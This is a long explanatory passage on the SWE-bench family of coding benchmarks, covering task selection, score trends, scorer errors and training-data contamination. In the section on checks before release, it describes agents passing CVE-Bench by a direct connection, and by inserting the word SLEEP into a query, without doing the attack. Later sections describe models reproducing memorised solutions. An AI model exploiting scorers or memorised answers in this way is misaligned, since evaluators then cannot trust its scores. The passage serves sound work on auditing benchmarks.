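These assumptions seem reasonable for a small fault with an obvious correct result, such as a calculation that returns the wrong number. They are much weaker for new features, where programmers have many choices about names and behaviour. Most later versions of SWE-bench try to address one of these weaknesses or the limited choice of projects.

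### Verified keeps the clearest tasks

Jimenez and colleagues, who built SWE-bench, also made its first smaller version, SWE-bench Lite, because running all 2,294 tasks was slow and expensive. Lite has 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to address quality problems it had found in SWE-bench. Some tests rejected correct repairs, some issues could be interpreted in several ways, and some tests failed because of the computer's set-up. All three faults make agents look less capable than they are.

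OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task independently. The final set contains 500 of the reviewed tasks.

The reviewers selected tasks but did not rewrite them, so the 500 still rely on the original issues and tests. The selection probably also made the benchmark easier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 tasks in Verified that need changes to only one or two lines. Small repairs are easier to describe clearly and test correctly, so selecting for clear tasks tends to favour them.

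Verified became the standard version, and developers regularly reported their scores on it when they released new models. Later audits found that many faulty tasks had passed the review.

### Other languages and a supply of new tasks

All of the original tasks are in Python, so a high score might not carry over to companies that use other languages. Several groups have applied the same method to other languages. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth from SWE-bench-java to versions with several languages. Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, including Java, Go and Rust. SWE-bench Multilingual has only 300 tasks, but according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) they come from 42 repositories and cover nine languages. With an average of about seven tasks per repository, no single project can dominate the score as Django does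 in the original.

SWE-bench Multimodal adds tasks with images. In the original SWE-bench, 32% of the matplotlib tasks already had images in the issue, and a model that reads only text can't see what is wrong with a chart.

Other versions address the age of the tasks. Once a repair is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may remember the solution. Jimenez and colleagues planned for this in 2023. GitHub constantly receives new issues and pull requests, so a benchmark can add tasks newer than a model's training data. SWE-MERA, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists among its references, describes itself as a "dynamic benchmark" of this kind.

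To add tasks continually, a pipeline has to automate the work that Jimenez and colleagues did by hand, especially installing each project. It also has to either skip a review like Verified's or repeat it for every new batch. Skipping it is risky, because Verified's reviewers started with tasks that had passed all the automatic filters, and fewer than a third reached the final set. Adding tasks continually also makes scores from different months harder to compare, as they are on Online-Mind2Web.

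### Pro asks for longer changes

By September 2025 the leading models scored over 70% on Verified. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, wanted longer tasks, a wider range of software, and code that models had not seen in training.

Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
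|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from start-ups, with published scores |

The public and held-out sets use software with licences that may discourage companies from training on it, and the commercial set uses code that was never public. Most published scores are for the 731 public tasks, which are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

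Deng and colleagues excluded small edits. The average gold patch in SWE-bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. They also limited each repository to about 100 tasks so that an agent could not score well by being good at a single project.

They also changed the method, looking for two consecutive commits that together show a problem and its solution rather than starting from a pull request that mentions an issue. The older commit supplies the starting code, and the newer one supplies the gold patch and the tests. People then wrote the instructions, using whatever commit messages, issues and discussions were available.

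The instructions have up to three parts. A problem statement, written like an issue, describes what is wrong or missing. A list of requirements gives details that the tests check. If the tests call new functions, a third part gives their names and inputs. Engineers ran the tests several times to remove any with inconsistent results, and reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. Its import system looked up book details on Amazon and another database, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The requirements name the function that must fetch the data, `stage_from_google_books`, and list the details it must collect. They also require the code to log a warning and save nothing if Google returns more than one book. Without that requirement, a programmer could reasonably have chosen the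 first result, and the tests might have rejected that choice.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the extra instructions matter by removing the requirements and function names.

| Model | Full instructions | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Each model lost about two-thirds of its successes. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent has more freedom. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also indicate which files to look at and which unusual cases to handle, so some of the rejected patches may have been wrong. Someone would have to read them to find out which were valid.

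The extra instructions also change what the benchmark measures. A user's bug report describes a symptom, and the programmer has to find the cause and decide what the program should do instead. An agent working on Pro has most of those decisions made for it. In its announcement, Scale AI criticises earlier benchmarks for leaving out ambiguous issues, but Pro's instructions remove the ambiguity before the agent starts. Pro's tasks are longer than Verified's, and the extra instructions make them less like the reports users write.

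### How long each version stayed hard

The main scores are below. They come from different set-ups, so the dates are more informative than small differences between the numbers.

| Date | Version | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Claude 2 with retrieval |
| May 2024 | SWE-bench | 12.5% | SWE-agent |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | – |
| September 2025 | Pro, public | 23.3% | GPT-5 |
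| By February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% | – |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 2026 | Pro, public | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 |

Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. That score reflects the test's set-up as well as the model's ability. The repositories were far too long for the models of 2023 to read, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, the formula behind WebShop's search engine, to pick out files that shared words with the issue. The model then had to write a patch from those files in one try. In one setting, the search for almost half of the tasks found none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2 also struggled to write patches in the required format, and only 43% of them could be applied to the code.

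Better search would not have made the benchmark easy. Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the tasks when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the gold patch changes.

Interaction made a larger difference. SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model look through a repository and edit it step by step, resolved 12.5% of the tasks in spring 2024. The best result with retrieval was 3.8%, from Claude 3 Opus. The two results used different models, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap.

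Most attention moved to Verified after it appeared. According to OpenAI, scores rose quickly at first and then slowed, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because models had memorised some of the solutions, and recommended Pro instead.

Scores on Verified rose again after that. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Both scores are higher than a fair test would allow, because OpenAI's audit in February had judged about one task in six to be extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a capable programmer. Mythos 5 must have passed most of those tasks too, and scores this high are hard to read as a measure of skill at repairing code.

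Scores on Pro rose even faster, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The starting figure makes the improvement look bigger than it was because GPT-5 scored 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting with a spending limit of $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also report results without that limit.

| Model | With $2 limit | Without $2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
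| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 43.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score more than doubled without any change to the model. If the starting point is about 43% instead of 23%, the rise to 80.3% is 37 points instead of 57. That is still a very fast improvement on tasks that Deng and colleagues expected to take a professional hours or days.

The versions can be compared by how long each stayed hard, meaning that the best score was below 50%. The original SWE-bench was probably still hard when Verified replaced it ten months after its release. Verified stayed hard for a year at most, since the best score had reached 74.9% by August 2025. Pro stayed hard for four months at most, since Claude Opus 4.5 was in use by January 2026 and CAIS lists a score of 51.6% that Anthropic reported for it.

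The commercial part of Pro may have stayed hard for longer. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on it in 2025, compared with 22.7% on the public tasks. Startups' code may be harder to work on, or models may do better on code that resembles their training data.

By late 2026, developers were moving away from both versions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed". Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal but none on Verified. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published with the model in November, has no SWE-bench score. It lists 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, two newer coding benchmarks.

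Some newer tests are much longer than any single pull request. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and an average attempt uses 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In June 2026 the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Each task counts for five percentage points, so the benchmark can show that agents still fail at very long projects but can't rank agents with similar scores.

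OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would avoid many of the problems with reused tests, but somebody would have to write and check a scorer for every task, work that SWE-bench avoided.

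## Checking whether the scorer is right

Audits have found that the developers' tests in SWE-bench reject many correct repairs and accept many wrong ones. Scorers written specially for a benchmark can have the same faults, so designers have to test a scorer before using it on agents.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy score. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. A task on a website that has shut down lacks task validity because even a capable agent can't complete it. *Outcome validity* means that an agent gets a positive score if and only if it completed the task. A task whose tests accept a wrong repair lacks outcome validity.

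Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of about 40 checks that also covers how designers report their results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting requirement.

### Four checks to run before release

The simplest check is to submit the reference solution as if it were an agent's answer. If the scorer rejects it, either the task or the scorer is broken. InterCode did this, and SWE-bench's second filter does it automatically. The check costs little to run because it needs no language model.

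The designer should also run an agent that does nothing and check any task it passes. Zhu and colleagues used such an agent to expose the fault in tau-bench's airline tasks. SWE-bench avoids this fault because every task has a fail-to-pass test.

Next, the designer runs real agents and looks for surprising results. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible. If they succeed only on difficult tasks, they may have found a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found one this way in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the scorer checked only whether anything had contacted that server. Agents passed this check every time because the server was on their network and they could connect to it directly, without attacking the website. After Zhu and colleagues blocked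 direct connections, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

Another CVE-Bench attack shows why it also helps to read the scorer's rules. The agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The scorer looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This flaw overestimated performance by 32.5%.

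Finally, the designer measures *test coverage*, the share of the relevant code that the tests run. A test can't catch a mistake in a line it never runs. Even complete coverage doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, since a test can run a line without checking its result. The tests also need a good range of inputs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, runs each agent's program on random numbers and compares the results with those of a correct program. The numbers vary, but they always have the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other layouts passed. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

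### What scorer errors do to a score

Let s be an agent's true success rate. The false-reject rate r is the share of its correct solutions that the scorer rejects, and the false-accept rate a is the share of its wrong solutions that the scorer accepts. The observed score is then:

observed score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the scorer has a false-reject rate of 20% and a false-accept rate of 10%. The scorer rejects 12 of the 60 correct solutions and accepts 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The agent scores 48 + 4 = 52%, eight points too low.

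The same scorer is too generous to a weak agent and too harsh on a strong one.

| True success rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 17% |
| 60% | 48 | 4 | 52% |
| 90% | 72 | 1 | 73% |

The scorer rejects a fifth of all correct solutions, so no agent can score above 80% here. For an agent that solves exactly a third of the tasks, wrong acceptances offset wrong rejections, and its score is right even though about 13% of the individual verdicts are wrong. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that the scorer judges individual solutions correctly.

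If the scorer's error rates are the same for every agent, it shrinks the gaps between agents' scores but doesn't change their order, except by chance. In this example, the gaps shrink to 70% of their true size (1 − r − a).

The ranking of agents can change when the scorer's error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A often designs its own solutions, which strict tests tend to reject. Agent B follows the project's conventions but skips unusual cases that the tests don't cover. On 100 tasks, their results might be as follows.

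| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 50 |
| Correct but rejected | 12 (20%) | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong solutions | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong but accepted | 2 (5%) | 6 (12%) |
| Observed score | 50% | 54% |

Agent A is ten points better but finishes four points behind. An average error rate for the whole benchmark would not reveal this.

Most audits measure only part of the formula because they check either failures or passes. An audit of failures can find only false rejects, which make scores too low, and an audit of passes can find only false accepts, which make scores too high.

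### Correct repairs that fail on Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly covered failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

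The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500 in Verified, which is probably a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362. That 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI estimated earlier.

One task with overly strict tests comes from Pylint. Its tests import `get_annotation`, a function the issue doesn't mention. The issue asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to include type hints in its diagrams. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If `get_annotation` doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the tests in the file, so an agent can fail even if pyreverse now draws exactly the right diagrams.

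A task from the algebra system SymPy shows the other common fault. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, where xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it should find 0 for x⁵ = 289 mod 17, because 289 is 17 × 17.

The developers' pull request fixed this fault and two others, and also made the function work when p is not a prime number. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three faults. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

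Both tasks pass the reference-solution check, because the gold patch contains the function and fixes all three faults. A reviewer has to judge what a programmer could have known from the description alone. This is easier with failed attempts to look at, which may be one reason the 2024 reviewers missed these tasks.

### Broken tasks on Pro

SWE-bench Pro gives the agent written requirements and function names to try to prevent this kind of mismatch. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and still judged about 30% of them broken.

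An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

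The two reviews didn't always agree on what was wrong with a task, but they found the same four main types of fault.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the instructions don't give | False rejects |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | False rejects |
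| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False rejects |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False accepts |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because of these results. The audit probably missed some broken tasks, because nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter hadn't flagged.

A broken task isn't always impossible, so the result is compatible with the 80.3% that Claude Mythos 5 scored on the same tasks. Passing every sound task would give a model 70%, and passing about a third of the broken 30% would bring it to 80.3%.

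Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, because an incomplete repair is enough. The engineers considered this the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, which could account for most of the ten points above 70%. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found it in only 4.1%, so low coverage may explain less.

Models can also pass some tasks whose tests are too strict. Such a test accepts any repair that matches the developers' choices, which a model can sometimes predict from the names and conventions in the rest of the code. A model may also have memorized those choices in training, which helped GPT-5.2 with at least one Verified task that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

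The 80.3% score therefore probably includes some wrong repairs and excludes some correct ones. Without the error rates for Mythos 5 itself, we can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

### Wrong repairs that pass

Several researchers have studied the opposite error by re-scoring patches that had already passed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents to measure how much this misses.

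| Agent | Score on Verified | Score with all developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests failed, and the scores fell by 4.5 points. One of the failed patches changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. Django's existing decoding function apparently couldn't read the result. A test for that function already existed in a file that the scorer didn't run.

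This fault is fairly easy to fix because the extra tests already exist. But developers' tests don't cover everything, so Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the gold patch, but not both. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch.

A patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Issue descriptions often leave out what should happen in unusual cases, so even a careful reader may have no basis for judging the patch.

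One of the clear errors was in SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point raised an error saying that its coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. Ordinary points then worked, but so did points that really had imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject and the hidden tests didn't include.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the three agents' scores were about six points too high in total, counting only the patches that were certainly wrong. Two-thirds of the sample remained undecided, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

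*UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 patches that had wrongly passed SWE-bench Verified and 176 that had wrongly passed the smaller SWE-bench Lite. Correcting these errors changed 11 of the 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found far more errors by looking for ways to fool the tests. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. For each task, a language model wrote new tests, including some for relevant lines of code that no test had run. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and more tests to catch them.

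Writing deliberately wrong patches helped much more than improving coverage. The model's initial tests rejected at least one agent's patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The coverage step raised that number to 198, and the wrong patches raised it to 251.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or about 20% of those that had passed. The top five agents scored as follows.

| Agent | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
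|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 | 6 |

TRAE and live-SWE-agent swapped places, much like agents A and B in the made-up example. TRAE lost 83 passes and live-SWE-agent lost 60, so TRAE went from seven tasks ahead to 16 behind.

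The number of changed positions can be misleading, however. When Yu and colleagues applied the tests from *UTBoost* to the same 30 agents, scores fell by only 0.7 points on average, but 24 agents changed position because their scores were close together. Rank correlation shows the difference between the two sets of tests better. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.98 using the *UTBoost* tests and 0.82 using Yu and colleagues' own tests.

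Adding tests can also create false rejects. Yu and colleagues checked their tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the scores above. If they had excluded the changes to those 53 tasks, the average drop would have been 11.2 points rather than 14.6.

Even their main example of a wrong patch is debatable. It comes from a Django issue about changing how a password is passed to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches don't. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. The conversion makes the code safer, but most passwords are already text, and a programmer could reasonably think the issue didn't require it.

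The 20% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, whereas the false-accept rate in the formula is the share of wrong patches that passed. TRAE originally had 394 passes and 106 failures. If the 83 rejected passes and all 106 failures were wrong, TRAE wrote 189 wrong patches and the original tests accepted 83 of them, a false-accept rate of 44%. The rate would be higher if some of the failures were correct, as OpenAI's audit suggests. For the same reason, the new score of 62.2% isn't a reliable measure of TRAE's true success rate.

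### DeepSWE's purpose-written tests

Since reused tests can be both too strict and too weak, an alternative is to write new tests for the benchmark. The company Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, which it released in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages. The tasks are new, and each has a hand-written scorer that checks what the program does rather than how the code does it.

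*DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by one of Datacurve's founding engineers, gives a simple example of such a test. A function called `runHook` has to run code that the user supplies, including code that takes a moment to finish. The tests call the function once with code that finishes immediately and once with code that doesn't, and check that the user's code ran and that `runHook` waited for it. The agent can organise the rest of its solution in any way.

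VentureBeat (2026) describes a task on Pro where the tests depended on how the code was organised internally. The developers had moved some code into a separate helper function. An agent's solution put the same logic directly where the program needed it, which was equally valid, but failed because the tests tried to import the developers' helper.

Tests of behaviour also allow shorter instructions, since the agent doesn't need a list of function names. DeepSWE's instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of Pro's, although its reference solutions are roughly five times as long. The task writers are often maintainers or major contributors to the projects, so they know what a realistic request looks like.

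Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too few tasks on finding the cause of a bug or on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Refactoring is especially hard to score with tests of behaviour, because they should give the same results before and after. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the scorers don't seem to check whether the code is easy to maintain.

### Datacurve's comparison with Pro

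Datacurve compared DeepSWE's scorers with Pro's. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten agent configurations three times on each task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then read each patch and the record of the agent's work, and judged whether the patch solved the task.

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects | 24% | 1.1% |
| False accepts | 8.5% | 0.3% |

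The false-reject rates are shares of the attempts that the judging model labeled correct, and the false-accept rates are shares of those it labeled wrong, so both fit the formula without conversion. An agent that actually solves half the tasks would score about 42% on Pro and just under 50% on DeepSWE.

The rates are less certain than they would be with 900 separate tasks, because the 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks. One task with an unfair test can produce up to 30 false rejects. The 24% rate also can't hold for every agent on all of Pro, because a perfect agent would then score 76%, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Either the sample had an unusually large share of strict tests, or newer models are better at writing solutions that Pro's tests accept.

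The rates also depend on the judging model, because they measure how often the scorer and the judge disagree, and either could be wrong. If the judge accepts a patch that misses a requirement and the tests correctly reject it, the result counts as a false reject. The very low rates on DeepSWE suggest that the judge made few random mistakes there. But the judge and the scorer could make the same mistake, and the judge may be less reliable on Pro, where the instructions are longer and sometimes contradict the tests.

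Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing its own product with a rival's. It sells coding data for training and evaluating models, according to Y Combinator's *Datacurve* page. *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI* (Brandom, 2025) describes it as a competitor of the company that built Pro.

OpenAI's audit, which relied partly on human engineers, supports the general finding about Pro. Most of the fault types it found lead to false rejects. The evidence on false accepts is less consistent. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, which is more than a false-accept rate of 8.5% can explain, because at that rate wrong patches could add at most 8.5 points to a score.

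Some of this difference arises because Yu and colleagues used only tasks that at least one agent had passed. Some of their new tests may also have been too strict. But the judging model may have missed errors that only appear when the code runs on an unusual input, so the true false-accept rate on Pro could well be higher than 8.5%.

DeepSWE's own scorers also had faults. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, submitted all 113 reference solutions to their scorers, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first, all of them failed because the test computer lacked software that every task needed. After Kim installed it, 109 passed and four still failed, even when rerun one at a time.

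Kim didn't establish why. The tasks could be broken, their tests could give inconsistent results, or software they rely on could have changed since Datacurve built them. Datacurve's comparison could easily have missed all four tasks, since a random sample of 30 out of 113 would include none of them about 29% of the time. The Hacker News commenter found another suspicious task, which every model failed in all four attempts. At least one failure seemed to come from a problem connecting to a web browser rather than from the agent's code.

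About two weeks after Kim's audit, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed problems caused by changes in other software, removed tests with inconsistent results, and moved the scoring to a separate container. Most scores changed by less than four points, but GPT-5.5 at its medium setting rose from 48% to 54%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Datacurve ran the agents again, so some of this may be chance, but nine points is more than the gap between several neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

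## Keeping answers and scorers out of the agent's reach

Even if a scorer judges every patch correctly, an agent's score can rise without any improvement in its ability. The model may have read the solution during training, which researchers call *contamination*. The agent may find the solution during the test, on the internet or in files the designers forgot to remove. It may also be able to change the scoring program's verdict.

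### Asking a model what it remembers

SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because its solutions are part of popular open-source projects, and developers train models on that code. Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to find out what another model had memorized about the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 received a task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to question the other model. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 could adjust its questions. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published.

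All three models that OpenAI questioned remembered details of some tasks.

- GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and part of a sentence about logins without a username. It reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for a task from Astropy, an astronomy package, and quoted a comment from the affected lines word for word.
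- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task. It gave the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence because the question gave it almost nothing to work from. The Opus example is weaker than it looks, because the gold patch for that task only deletes lines, and those are the lines Opus quoted. They were in Astropy before the repair, so Opus could have learned them without seeing the repair. An agent taking the test can read them anyway.

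The probe shows that all three models were trained on some of the material. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

Long passages of exact text are harder to explain in any other way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from *HumanEval*, an older set of short Python problems, and then wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a typo from the original. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems and their solutions.

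### How memory helps with unfair tests

A vague memory can be enough for a model to pass a task whose tests check for something the description leaves out. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It could have learned this without remembering the patch, because the parameter is also mentioned in Django's release notes.

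GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On tasks like these, a weaker model that has memorized the release notes can pass where a more skilled model that has never seen them will probably fail. As agents improve and the leading models solve nearly all the fair tasks, the unfair ones account for more of the difference between the models' scores.

### How much memory adds to a score

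In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tried to measure memorisation across whole benchmarks. They gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the best result was 53%.

Some of this gap may exist because certain projects are easier to guess about. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing older and newer issues from the same projects. Models had to rewrite the functions that the gold patch changes, with the originals deleted. In Claude 4 Opus's answers, 35% of the five-token sequences matched the developers' code on the older issues, which come from Verified, but only 18% did on the newer ones. This is good evidence that the model remembered the older code, but not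 that it needed the memory to solve the tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested that by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the fault without changing what it did. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. They kept the fault and the tests the same.

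| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with those of the other three models. For those three, renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue made little or no difference.

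But `LedgerSuite` is also a worse name than `QuerySet` for code that handles database queries, so the disguise could make a task harder even for someone who had never seen the project. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but chance could have hidden a drop. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter, and a quarter of 19 is only about five tasks.

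Comparing agents' patches with the gold patches gives only weak evidence for or against memorisation. As Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*, a model can work out the developers' patch from a detailed issue, or it can remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, made this comparison for tasks in which agents write tests, and found that successful answers typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference. Its developers accept that this doesn't rule out memorisation.

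BenchChecker instead checks whether the model could have learned the repair. It first tests whether the model can complete unusual snippets from the repository, which would be hard to guess without having seen them. It then checks whether the project's code already contained the repair at the model's training cutoff date. If both are true, BenchChecker counts the task as contaminated. It needs only the model's text output, while many older methods need the probabilities behind each word. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that this requirement excludes most commercial models.

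BenchChecker flagged 326 of the 500 tasks for the top agent on the Verified leaderboard. The agent solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of the unflagged ones, a relative drop of 5%. For a model from 2023, the drop was 42.5%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, excluding the flagged ones lowered the success rates of the ten leading agents by a fifth or more. But at most 25 unflagged tasks were that long, and two more successes on them would have almost eliminated the top agent's drop.

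These results are compatible with signs that newer models remember more solutions. A newer model may still depend on them less, because it can solve most of the tasks anyway. Liang and colleagues tested memory by giving models the code just before each repair and asking them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one part of the repair exactly on 12% of the Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 32%. Contamination probably adds only a few points to a leading model's total on Verified, and most of the benefit is on hard or unfair tasks.

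### New tasks become old quickly

Datacurve released DeepSWE's newly written tasks in May 2026. By November, there were signs that models had adapted to them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' success rates on 89 of the tasks with their rates on MaxxBench's versions, which change the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drops don't prove that the models were trained on the originals.

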